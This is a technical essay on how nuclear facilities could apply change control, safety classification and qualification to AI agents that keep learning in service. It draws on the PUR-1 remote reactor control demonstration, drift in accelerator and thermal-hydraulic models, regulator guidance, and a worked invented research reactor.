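# Change control for scientific AI agents that keep learning in safety-critical settings

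## Learning agents, reactors and the idea of change control

Change control is the procedure by which an organisation describes, assesses, approves, tests, installs and records a modification. Nuclear operators apply it strictly to the software in their plants, because a small change can invalidate the analysis on which a regulator based its permission. The practice developed around programs that stay the same until somebody edits them. AI systems often keep changing, because their owners retrain them on new data, they accumulate stored notes, and suppliers replace the underlying models. Laboratories have also begun to connect AI to machines where an error could hurt someone.

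In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue University announced that they had adjusted the power of a research reactor remotely and automatically, partly with AI. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls this a first for the United States. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that the system linked high-performance computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia and the reactor, PUR-1, at Purdue in Indiana. The team began with an ordinary digital control loop, which corrects the difference between measured and desired power. They then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement learning model, which has learned by trial and reward which actions bring a system towards a goal. This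 model ran in software that simulates the physics inside the reactor.

An auxiliary control rod moved to smooth out small fluctuations in power. Its instructions came over the cloud link with the help of PUR-1's digital twin, a computer replica updated with live measurements from the plant. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full authority throughout. Chris Ritter, who directs scientific computing and AI at the Idaho laboratory, said these systems "always have the final say in this experiment".

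PUR-1 is a low-risk place to try this. It dates from 1962, and its output would run about ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. It is also the only reactor with all-digital controls that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-way link that carries measurements out of the reactor's control system but lets no commands in. The digital twin sends commands only to a separate testbed in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and rod. The rod is made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container and slightly changes the neutron population by displacing water. It is probably the auxiliary rod used in the July demonstration, although the paper does not describe that test.

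Idaho National Laboratory's account does not indicate that the model kept learning while it moved the rod. The demonstration is evidence that AI can act on a working reactor, but it does not show what happens when the AI changes from one month to the next. Fusion research shows why that question is pressing. PACMAN, control software from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University, has run in five experiments on a real fusion device. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that particles in the device can become unruly within a few thousandths of a second. No operator can approve each action at that speed, so people have to exercise judgement earlier, when they decide which version of the software may run and how much it may do.

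### How a learning agent changes in service

A learning agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, and whose behaviour changes in response to new data after it enters service. The most familiar way this happens is through changes to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but an agent built around one can still behave differently from one week to the next. "Update" therefore has to mean any change that can alter the agent's behaviour, whether to its weights, memory, prompts, tools, data sources or the software that runs the model.

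Scheduled retraining is the easiest to trace because staff gather new data, train a new version and install it at a known moment. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) separates periodic retraining, which follows the calendar, from informed retraining, which starts when a detector finds that incoming data have moved away from the training data. Staff must also choose between training on the full history and training on a sliding window of recent records. A sliding window keeps the model close to the plant's present condition, but rare events, which safety reviewers care about most, drop out of the training data once they are old enough.

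Continuous online learning adjusts the model while it is in use, possibly after every measurement, so there may be no moment at which a new version begins. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation IV Reactors* proposes a design for a salt-cooled reactor that adjusts itself online, with a separate algorithm enforcing limits on pump flow and temperature. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, a review by Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), distinguishes online learning, which takes in new data with no mechanism for keeping old knowledge, from continual learning, which tries to retain that knowledge. The loss of earlier competence is called catastrophic forgetting.

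An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. PUR-1's digital twin includes a language-model assistant that answers questions using live data and passages retrieved from operator logs, technical specifications and operating procedures. If someone revises a procedure or adds a month of logs, the assistant may answer the same question differently. New prompts and tools have a similar effect. The twin's interface lets an operator swap one neutron simulation code for another, and any agent relying on that tool would then receive different numbers.

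A facility is less likely to notice a supplier replacing its agent's model than any other change. If an agent depends on a language model hosted by an outside company, the company can retire that model and serve a newer one through the same connection. The facility then has a different agent, though nobody there has modified anything. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) observes that ordinary software changes only in its code, whereas a learned system changes in its code, its model and its data. Present-day agents change in more than these three ways.

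### Drift and the case for updating

The simplest answer to all this would be to forbid updates. The trouble is drift, a growing mismatch between the data or process a model learned from and the one it now meets. Write *x* for what the model sees and *y* for what it has to predict. Their joint distribution factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

and either factor can move. Data drift is a change in p(x): a controller that trained on operation at half power now meets full power. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x): the same rod movement now produces a different change in power, perhaps because a new experiment in the core absorbs neutrons. (Usage varies, and *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution.) The difference matters in practice. Rajput and colleagues point out that inputs can shift while the learned relationship still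 holds, so a detector that watches only the inputs may set off retraining that nobody needs.

Accelerator operators have longer experience with data drift than reactor operators do. Accelerator data shift after long shutdowns and maintenance, and also during steady running as components age and heat up. Often no instrument records the cause. At the SPEAR3 accelerator, operators repeatedly had to re-tune the beam's path. The closest correlate investigators found was ambient temperature, which suggested that the equipment was expanding and contracting with outdoor or building temperature. Rajput and colleagues report that few machine learning systems have been deployed at accelerators and fewer still have stayed in long-term use. They attribute this largely to drift, but also to missing software infrastructure.

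*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test in reactor engineering. The study used an electrically heated loop that reproduces the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. The researchers trained a model on normal operation, power reductions and a simulated loss of power to forecast 77 temperatures, pressures and flows ten seconds ahead. They then tested it in two situations outside its training: the loop with added heat pipes, which opened a new path for heat to escape, and an unfamiliar schedule of power and flow. Without updates, the model had an average error of 7.06 and exceeded the warning threshold of 5 in 56.8% of forecasts. Updates that had to pass fixed acceptance tests reduced the error to 6.54. When a group of language-model agents also reviewed the evidence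 at every step, while the fixed tests still determined which updates were accepted, the error fell to 5.72 and the share of forecasts above the threshold fell to 35.8%.

These figures give limited support for updating. The error averages temperatures, pressures and flow rates, so it cannot be converted into a temperature margin. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, fell only from 35.4 to 33.2, and large misses are the ones that endanger equipment. The comparison also uses only six paired runs. But the frozen model did get worse when the plant changed, and it would have stayed worse under a rule against updates.

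Updating a model also carries risks. Lim and colleagues warn that aggressive online learning can amplify sensor faults, fit recent data too closely and erase what the model learned about earlier conditions. A model that trains on readings from a faulty thermometer can keep making errors after the thermometer is repaired, whereas a frozen model is misled only while the fault lasts. Theos and colleagues take a middle position for PUR-1, proposing periodic checks of data-driven models against new operating data, with recalibration or retraining when a check shows a need. In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) count the ability to retrain on updated information among the benefits of AI.

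### Control, protection and the licensing basis

A reactor's control system keeps the plant where its operators want it. Much of this work consists of small corrections. In a full operating cycle that Theos and colleagues recorded at PUR-1, for example, holding power steady required adjusting only one of the three control rods. The separate protection system has a narrower job. It compares certain measurements with fixed limits and, if one passes its limit, shuts the reactor down or starts emergency functions such as cooling. Engineers keep the two systems apart so that a fault that drives the power up does not also disable the equipment that would stop the rise.

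The joint regulators' paper uses protection systems to illustrate automation, which acts on a specific task by rules laid down in advance. It contrasts this with autonomy, the capacity to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A learned controller belongs nearer the autonomous end, and designers can tolerate that in a control system because a simpler device stands behind it. They cannot ignore its errors, however. Each time the controller pushes the plant to a limit it makes a demand on the protection system, and to a first approximation

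frequency of unprotected events = frequency of demands × probability of failure on demand

where the last term is the chance that the protection fails when called on. Suppose a retrained controller causes one demand a year where its predecessor caused one in ten years. The frequency of unprotected events rises tenfold, although nobody has touched the protection system.

Arguments of this kind make up much of the licensing basis, the documents and analyses that support the regulator's permission to operate. For a research reactor, these include a safety analysis, which works through events such as an unintended rod withdrawal, and technical specifications, which set the operating limits and tests that the operator must observe. The safety analysis assumes certain facts about the equipment, such as how fast a rod can move, at what power the protection system acts, and how strongly an experiment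 can affect the chain reaction. A modification matters to the regulator to the extent that it changes those facts. In the United States, a rule determines which changes an operator may make on its own authority and which need approval first.

Qualification is the evidence and review that show a system is fit for its assigned safety role. For software, it applies to one identified version of a program, which becomes the baseline against which engineers judge every later change. This works because code does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, an unedited program should do next year what it did in the test, so the test results still apply until somebody modifies it. Each modification has an author and a date, and reviewers can concentrate on the lines that differ and the functions those lines affect.

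Retraining undermines much of change control. It can change every weight slightly, so reviewers have no short list of altered lines to read. With continuous learning, there may be no single date on which the model changed. Freezing the model gives reviewers a fixed version again, but drift in its operating conditions can still make old test results a poor guide to present behaviour.

When instruments at a nuclear plant drift in service, technicians recalibrate them against a reference, within written tolerances, without reopening the licence each time. Retraining a controller with one or two adjustable constants may be comparable, but the analogy is weaker for a neural network. Recalibrating a pressure gauge has a predictable effect across its range, whereas retraining a network on a month of uneventful data can change how it responds to an upset that did not occur that month.

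### An invented research reactor

In this invented example, a university runs a small research reactor with two learned components. One is a controller that makes small rod movements to keep power near the level the operators set. Staff retrain it every month on plant data. The other is a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation. It estimates fuel temperature for the safety analysis of planned experiments, such as placing a new sample beside the core.

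Strictly, only the controller is a learning agent, since the surrogate takes no action. The surrogate still influences what happens in the reactor, because staff rely on its estimates to decide which experiments may go ahead.

PUR-1 shows why a laboratory would want such a surrogate. Each detailed neutron simulation for the reactor's digital twin at first took about two hours, and later about 18 minutes, while a surrogate trained on some 2,500 of those runs produces a result in under a second. The surrogate's neutron map differed from the simulation by 3.62% on average, with local gaps of up to 70%, mostly where the flux was so low that small absolute errors become large percentages. The surrogate's error was larger against measurements from the reactor itself. When the team irradiated gold foils there, the simulation differed from the measured values by 6.75% on average and the surrogate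 by 17.81%.

The invented components also fail differently. If the controller gets worse after a monthly update, the power instruments show it within moments, and the protection system serves as a backup. An error in the surrogate may produce no signal. If it underestimates the temperature of one fuel plate, staff may approve an experiment with less safety margin than they think, and a protection system that acts on total power may never detect a local hot spot. PUR-1 has too few sensors to measure the temperature distribution in the core directly, so its team reconstructs it with models.

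## Deciding what the agent may affect

The facility has to decide what the agent can affect and what happens when it is wrong before deciding how strictly to control its updates. An agent that drafts maintenance notes needs much less scrutiny than one that moves control rods, even if they share a model and a retraining schedule.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort nuclear uses of AI into four regions, based on how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

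| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: most freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to catch a fault |
| **Failure could affect safety or security significantly** | Region 3: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

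Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether staff have time to check the AI's output. In region 3 they can check an output before they use it, and the danger is an error that nobody notices. In region 4 a check may be technically possible but too slow to help, so either the AI has to work or something more robust has to contain its failure. The regulators do not put numbers on the chart.

Their own example shows how easily a system can end up in the wrong region. An AI analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine and decides which jobs the operator can drop. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down spuriously more often. The reactor then trips (shuts down automatically) more often too, and every trip is another demand on the protection system. The application can therefore affect safety even though the turbine only generates electricity and has no protective function. If a retrained version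 recommended slightly longer maintenance intervals, it could cause more trips without any visible fault, and the increase might take a year to appear in the records. Because the software's location is a poor guide to its effect on safety, staff have to trace the consequences of a wrong output through the plant until there are no further effects.

### Safety classes and the separation of protection

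Nuclear engineers use safety classification to set requirements based on how serious a failure would be. They sort the plant's functions by their importance to safety, then classify the equipment that performs them. The international standard IEC 61226 defines three categories of function: category A for those with a principal role in safety, such as shutting the reactor down, category B for those that complement category A, and category C for those with an auxiliary or indirect role. American practice has traditionally used a coarser division between safety-related equipment and everything else.

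The category determines how much evidence the regulator expects. Category A software has its own standard, IEC 60880, while categories B and C share a less demanding one, IEC 62138. For category A, developers trace each requirement through the design into the code, and people independent of the developers verify the result. Every modification requires new evidence, so a team that retrained a category A model each month would have to meet the category A standard each month. This is a practical reason to keep learning agents out of category A, however well they might perform there.

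Separating control from protection allows a controller to sit in a lower category. Suppose both systems read power from a single detector, and the detector starts to read low. The controller withdraws rods to raise the reading, and the protection system does nothing because it receives the same low reading. Designers therefore give the two systems separate sensors, or let them share a signal only through devices that stop faults in the control system from reaching the protection system. US design criteria for power reactors require that the protection system still meet all its own requirements after any single control component fails.

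The separation between a learning agent and the protection system has to cover data as well as wiring. At many nuclear plants, technicians adjust the protection system's neutron detectors to agree with a separate calculation of the reactor's heat output. If a learned model supplied that calculation, an update to the model could change the true power at which the protection system shuts the reactor down, even if no cable connected the two.

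### Four ways to connect an agent

The least intrusive arrangement is for the agent only to give advice. It controls nothing directly, so the worst an update can do is produce convincing bad advice that somebody follows.

If the agent is allowed to act, designers can place a conventional limiter between it and the machine to reject or reduce any command outside a fixed range. The worst an update can then do is produce the most harmful sequence of commands within that range. ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a case of this kind that British regulators and nuclear companies worked through in 2023. It involved a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure in which mechanical arms handle highly radioactive material. The group's main condition for autonomous operation was containment strong enough to withstand any force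 the arms could exert in a fault. Another option was to use weaker arms. With either design, an update might still make the robot spill something inside the box, but it could not make the arms break through the wall.

A conventional interlock, by contrast, does not restrict the agent until a measured quantity reaches a limit, then blocks the movement or shuts the machine down. A bad update can still push the plant to that limit repeatedly and cause any harm that the interlock does not measure.

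If the agent is part of the reactor's protection function, no simpler system backs it up. A bad update could leave the reactor running when it should stop, and staff might not find out until a shutdown was needed. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that in some applications the consequences of failure may make AI very hard to justify. A less risky design lets a learned monitor add a shutdown signal but never block a conventional one, so the worst result of an update is a run of needless shutdowns.

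For any of these designs, an analyst would like to know how often the agent fails. The three regulators state that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. ONR and Environment Agency draw the conservative conclusion that, where the consequences are significant, the user should assume that the AI has failed. If the agent and its backup fail independently, then

probability that both fail = p(agent fails) × p(backup fails)

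and setting the agent's term to 1 leaves only the backup's. The safety argument then rests on equipment that engineers know how to assess. It also follows that an update cannot use up reliability that nobody claimed for the agent, although it can still make demands on the backup more frequent.

The same group recommended locking down AI algorithms and controlling changes to them. It thought continuously learning systems might serve as an aid with no safety role, but would be hard to justify in any other role. These are workshop findings, not formal regulatory positions.

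### Limits for the invented controller

The controller in the invented research reactor moves one light rod. A gearbox caps the rod's speed at 2 millimetres per second, and mechanical stops confine it to 40 millimetres of travel. Physicists measure a rod's effect as reactivity, which expresses how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself. A small share of neutrons appear with a delay of up to a minute or so, and this delay makes a reactor controllable. One dollar (100 cents) of reactivity is the point at which the chain reaction can grow without waiting for them. If the rod adds at most half a cent per millimetre, then for any output whatever

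total reactivity added ≤ 0.5 × 40 = 20 cents

rate of addition ≤ 0.5 × 2 = 1 cent per second.

If all 20 cents of reactivity were added at once, power would jump by a factor of about 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and then double roughly every 25 seconds until something stopped it. At the permitted speed, power rises more gradually, and a protection system that trips at 110% of full power has time to act.

The key analysis is for unintended rod withdrawal. It must show that the fuel stays below its temperature limit when the rod moves in the worst way the hardware allows, from the worst starting condition the operating rules permit. Analysts cover a range of withdrawal speeds and starting powers because the fastest full withdrawal may not be the worst case. A fast power rise reaches the trip level before the fuel and coolant have warmed much, whereas a slow one can add heat for longer before the trip.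 The analysis also includes cases where an operator moves another rod at the same time. If the fuel stays safe in all these cases, the result does not depend on the model's weights, so monthly retraining does not invalidate it.

This works only if the limits are set in equipment that an update cannot alter. An update could change a speed cap in the agent's own configuration file, for example. The figure of half a cent per millimetre applies only to a particular core, so engineers have to check it again when they change the fuel or insert a strongly absorbing sample.

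### What the limits miss

A sequence of movements can be harmful even if each one is within limits. Suppose an update makes the controller run the reactor slightly above the intended power. In many reactors hotter fuel damps the chain reaction, so the controller gradually withdraws the rod to compensate, until it is near its upper stop. Operators then withdraw a heavier rod by hand so that the light one can return to the middle of its range. This lets the controller add up to 10 more cents of reactivity. Repeated over weeks, this could keep the fuel hotter than intended without any movement breaking a limit. Constant small reversals could also wear out the rod drive.

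The glovebox group suggested that non-AI systems could confirm a robot's movements one vector at a time. This would catch a single bad movement but could miss a series that is bad overall even though each movement is acceptable. The group also proposed separate monitors for side effects, such as more dust or waste than expected, which is closer to what the reactor needs. For the reactor, the equivalent would be a daily cap on total rod travel, with alarms on average power and on how often operators re-centre the rod.

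An agent's advice can bypass the limits on its actions, because an operator has more authority than the controller and can move the heavy rods or take a detector out of service. If an updated agent wrongly reports that a detector has failed, an operator who believes it may do something the agent's own limiter would have blocked. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may stop monitoring a system because it usually works, and then no longer serve as an effective backup. Operators today can memorise the logic of their circuits and compare one instrument with another. With a neural network they can only compare instruments, and only if the second instrument's reading reaches them without passing through the agent.

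The surrogate model poses a harder problem, because its error enters the safety analysis itself. Staff may approve an experiment only if

predicted fuel temperature + largest credible error ≤ temperature limit.

Suppose the prediction is 440 °C, the allowance for error is 30 °C and the limit is 500 °C, so the experiment passes. If retraining has raised the error for unusual samples to 80 °C and nobody has noticed, the fuel may reach 520 °C. The rod limits and trip settings still work as designed, but people chose them based on an analysis that no longer describes the core. Under the regulators' scheme this is region 3, even though the surrogate never moves any equipment.

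ONR and Environment Agency discussed a similar use of machine learning, to support claims about the structural integrity of components. For components of higher safety significance, the group thought AI could help to optimise margins if analysts treated its uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant components, ONR thought machine learning would be difficult to use as a primary argument. For the invented reactor, this suggests using the surrogate to screen dozens of experiments and running the detailed simulation for each one that staff intend to carry out.

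American guidance on this point is unfinished. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that a contractor's review found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides. The categories of gap include "implied manual actions" and "special computations", where a surrogate of this kind would most naturally fall. In September 2025 NRC staff were still discussing what form any new guidance should take. In November 2026 the NRC still described the existing framework as generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification.

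### Two proposed nuclear agents

The models in recent proposals have less authority than the word "agent" suggests. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to change a simulated reactor's power. Given the starting and target power, the model returns a position, start time and speed for each of two groups of rods. It issues one command per run and cannot correct it. In 2,000 simulated runs, 97.4% ended within 5% of the target and none missed by more than 10%. With a conventional six-setting rule, also limited to a single command, 75.8% ended within 5%. This is a weak comparison because real controllers correct themselves continuously, and the researchers do not claim to have beaten modern control methods.

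Their results on training data matter more for change control. When trained on 1,000 examples, the same model missed the target by more than 10% in 771 of the 2,000 runs. That fell to 89 runs with 10,000 examples and to none with 100,000. All three versions return the same six quantities in the same format, so a limiter that checks only rod position and speed could not reliably tell the best from the worst. A variant trained on two starting positions of the rods stayed within 5% of the target in 99.6% of runs from the original position but in 90.3% of runs from the mirrored one, where its largest error was 21.2%. Lee and colleagues state that the results do not establish that the model is safe to deploy. In the near term, they suggest using it for decision support, in which an operator tests its proposals in a simulator before approving one. This would put the model in region 3.

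*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant for digital control rooms. It finds the relevant steps in written procedures, locates the matching controls on the operator's screens and estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake. A "governance safety gate" then combines these estimates into a single measure of risk. When the risk is low, the assistant may help the operator navigate between screens. Above set thresholds, it can only suggest actions, which a person must approve.

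The test used a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, three graduate students (the paper later mentions six participants) and about three hours of data. The predicted task times and workloads agreed with the students' cursor movements and questionnaire answers. The researchers did not compare crews with and without the assistant, or count how many bad suggestions the gate stopped. A larger trial would not fix two weaknesses in the design. Part of the gate's risk estimate comes from a language model, so updating that model changes both the assistant and the gate that checks it. The gate also hands the decision to the operator when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator is least likely to check carefully.

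### Simplicity against the gains from learning

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures and expect fewer unknown ones. Where AI is worth using, they suggest pairing it with the simplest possible device that stops AI failures from causing harm. They add that AI may needlessly complicate some straightforward systems.

The case for letting an agent affect more is strongest where the current method already harms people. A robot in a glovebox spares technicians a radiation dose, and the three regulators agree that this benefit may far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the containment. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) goes further and sets out a gradual move towards uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance. ONR expects operators to compare the benefits and risks of an AI system with those of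 its alternatives over the system's whole life, though it concedes that real-world data for this are often scarce. It also summarises research that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI can work alongside other technology in a wide range of nuclear applications.

The evidence of a safety gain is weaker for reactor control. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which learned controllers followed changes in power more closely than simple fixed ones. Closer tracking improves performance, but it improves safety only if it reduces demands on the reactor's protection system, and neither of the two proposals includes a measurement of those demands.

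The argument for simplicity is therefore stronger for the invented reactor, where an ordinary control loop could hold the power steady. Its staff could try to justify the learned controller by showing that it causes fewer trips, but even if it does, monthly retraining makes this hard to show. If the ordinary loop caused four trips a year, about 72% of months would still pass without one. A month without trips is thus very weak evidence that the version running was better, and by the end of that month the staff have replaced it.

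## Qualifying the first version and fixing the baseline

Nuclear engineers use a method whose outline dates from the 1980s to qualify safety software and record the baseline for judging later changes. Most of the method assumes that a person wrote the program and another person can read it.

### The steps for conventional software

The software in the invented reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down at 110% of full power. Engineers first write this requirement so that a test can show whether the software meets it. For instance, when the median of three power readings reaches 110%, the software must release the shutdown rods within 0.2 seconds. They also specify what it must do when a reading is missing or implausible. In the design, one module handles this, and a programmer writes perhaps a dozen lines of code for it. Testers then feed in readings of 109.9%, 110% and 110.1%,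 disconnect a detector and time the response.

A traceability matrix links each requirement to its part of the design, its lines of code and its tests. Reviewers read it forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that isn't linked to any requirement, because that code might do something unwanted in conditions nobody tried.

Other people then check the developers' work. Verification establishes that each stage meets its specification, and validation establishes that the finished system does what it is meant to do. For the most critical software, the standard IEEE 1012 calls for checkers who choose their own methods, report to different managers from the developers and control their own budget.

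Development tools need control too. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can introduce a fault that is not in the source code. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest considering whether a tool could introduce or miss a fault, and whether staff can verify its output by other means. A configuration record identifies the source code, compiled program, tools, settings, hardware and test results so that an engineer could rebuild the same program years later.

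Several overlapping standards cover these steps. IEEE 7-4.3.2 sets criteria for programmable devices in safety systems, and IEEE's catalogue lists a 2026 edition that replaces the 2016 one. IEEE (2025) published the current edition of IEEE 1012, dated 2024, in August 2025. The 2006 edition of IEC 60880, which covers category A software, is still the published one. IEEE has approved a joint successor, and its final text was ready for formal approval in January 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Nuclear power plants*.

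American guidance lags behind the standards. NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* endorses the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, with some exceptions. IEEE 7-4.3.2 supplements a more general standard, IEEE 603. The NRC did not propose adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 until December 2025, in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025).

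The three regulators consider IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880 a starting point for AI, and think it unlikely that nuclear standards written for AI will be available soon. The invented controller is in a lower safety category than the two existing standards address, so its staff could apply the steps less strictly, but they would still need to know which steps can produce evidence about a neural network.

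### The same steps for a neural network

Suppose the controller is a small network that reads 12 signals once a second, including power, rod positions and coolant temperatures, and outputs a speed for the light rod. With two hidden layers of 64 units each, it has 5,057 weights.

Staff can write requirements for the result, such as keeping power within 1% of the target. They cannot write down the right rod speed for every combination of signals, and if they could, they would have little reason to train a network. The training data replace that specification but cover very few of the combinations. Dividing the range of each of the 12 signals into ten bands gives 10¹² combinations. Operating six hours a day, 20 days a month, produces about 5.2 million records a year, which would cover one combination in 190,000 even if every record fell in a different one. This ratio exaggerates the problem,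 because many combinations are physically impossible and a network can interpolate between neighbours. But upsets are rare, so the combinations they produce are among the most likely to be missing.

The code that runs the network is ordinary software that multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, so a reviewer can verify every line. But the same code could run a good network or a dangerous one, because the behaviour comes from the weights, and no weight corresponds to a specific requirement. Reviewers can still trace a requirement to a test, but they cannot trace it to the part of the network that meets it, or find parts that no requirement called for.

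A reviewer can learn little from reading the weights. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not what the network computes. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in 64! ways, about 10⁸⁹, so two files that differ almost everywhere can encode the same controller. Conversely, small changes to a few weights can alter the controller's response to an upset, and nothing in the file would mark those changes as important.

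The checkers must still be independent of the developers, and this matters more here because testing has to replace much of what review used to provide. The checkers need test data that the developers have never seen. They should choose it by event, such as a pump stopping or a detector failing, since a random sample of the plant's archive will have the same gaps as the training data. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems, because these systems have too many internal states.

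A network of 5,057 weights is small enough for a stronger method, in which solvers prove that a property holds for every input in a range. For example, they can prove that the controller never withdraws the rod when measured power is above 105%. This restores some of the lost link between requirement and product, but only for requirements that someone has written.

Tool control applies in part to the training program, which turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Staff can freeze its version and test it on problems with known answers, which will expose programming errors. But data do not determine one correct set of weights in the way that source code determines what the compiled program should do, so staff have to test the network itself to find out whether training went well.

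### American quality rules and the 2024 review

In the United States, these steps get much of their legal force from Appendix B, 18 quality assurance criteria that regulators added to the reactor licensing rules in 1970. The criteria apply to safety-related equipment at power and fuel reprocessing plants, while research reactors follow a lighter standard. One criterion requires that someone other than the original designer verify a design, and that controls on design changes match those on the original design. If retraining counts as a design change, a safety-related model would face the same monthly burden as a category A model.

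In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* reports complaints that Appendix B is inflexible, unfamiliar to many suppliers and does not cover software. Appendix T would have 11 criteria, modelled on an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers, and would match the effort required to each item's importance for safety. It would also require operators to document and control software throughout its life if it performs a safety function, verifies designs or analyses them.

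Only repeat plants could use Appendix T. An applicant would have to name an earlier plant of the same design and show that the new one does not change the classification, design, manufacture, construction or operation of equipment in the earlier plant's licensing basis. A repeat plant that replaced an ordinary control loop with a learned one might therefore not be eligible. Appendix T could also end the NRC's oversight of some suppliers, on the grounds that the NRC has already checked their products and methods at the earlier plant. This is reasonable for a pump that stays the same from plant to plant, but much less so for a model that its supplier keeps retraining.

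The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, support the proposal but see problems in its scope. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), they suggest reconsidering the restriction to repeat plants. They also point out that the software requirement for digital controls covers only safety functions under design-basis conditions, meaning the events a plant's design must withstand. The requirement would not cover controls that are not safety-related but still matter to defence in depth. A learned controller at a power plant would probably be in that group, while a surrogate used for safety analysis could come under the requirement for analysis software. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The final rule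 is planned for 29 December 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

The NRC had already examined how well its rules fit AI. The review began in June 2023 and produced a report in October 2024, which the agency files as ML24290A059. By the NRC's account, it covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with them. The contractor, Southwest Research Institute, considered whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave a reviewer enough help to evaluate it. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories into which the contractor sorted the 71 guides with potential gaps:

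- Implied manual actions: the guide assumes that a person does the work.
- Special computations: the guide gives too little help in evaluating calculations made with AI.
- Preoperational and initial testing: AI may need tests that the recommended programme lacks.
- Habitability: guidance on keeping control rooms fit for people may need to focus on equipment if a plant runs autonomously.
- Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting: the guide assumes that people carry out these checks. This is the largest category.
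- Safety software: the guides are adequate for AI but may need a supplement.
- Radiation safety support: the guide reserves tasks for certified professionals.
- Training and human factors: it is unclear whether operators should train for functions that AI has taken over.

None of the eight is devoted to models that change after approval. The verdict on safety software is also more favourable than the traceability difficulties suggest. It is sound for the development process, because a network's developers can plan, verify and keep records as the guides expect, but less convincing for the evidence. The contractor's own recommendations support this doubt. Dennis lists proposals for new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design and the documentation of predictions.

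The regulations themselves seldom prescribe calculation methods, which leaves open the use of AI. The exceptions are models of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, for which the rules require physics-based methods. A surrogate trained only on data could not replace those methods.

Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who presented the staff's follow-up work, called the current regulations "fairly flexible" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Flexible rules do not specify how much evidence is enough, and Dennis acknowledges in later slides that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. The staff group preferred either targeted documents, such as research letters and desk guides for inspectors, or one general guide on AI. It ranked new regulations and reliance on existing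 AI standards among the least attractive options.

### What the baseline must contain

A learning agent's baseline must record everything an update could change. The table shows a possible baseline for the first version of the invented controller.

| Item | Why it belongs in the baseline | The controller's record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They set the response to every input | One file of 5,057 numbers and its fingerprint |
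| Training data | Gaps and sensor faults pass into the model | 12 months of records, detector calibration dates, and a list of the records staff removed and why |
| Data order and random seeds | A different order or starting point gives different weights | The shuffled order, and the seeds for shuffling and for the starting weights |
| Training code | A changed setting can alter what the model learns | Program version, all settings and the rule for stopping |
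| Prompts | New instructions redirect a language model | None |
| Memory | Stored information carries past events into present decisions | A 60-second average of power, cleared at each start-up |
| Retrieved documents | A revised procedure can change an answer | None |
| Tools and data sources | The agent acts on what they return | 12 named sensor channels and the version of the program that filters them |
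| Numerical precision | Rounding can tip a decision | 32-bit arithmetic in training and in use |
| Hardware and compiler | They affect the order and method of calculation | Processor model, compiler version and all compiler settings |
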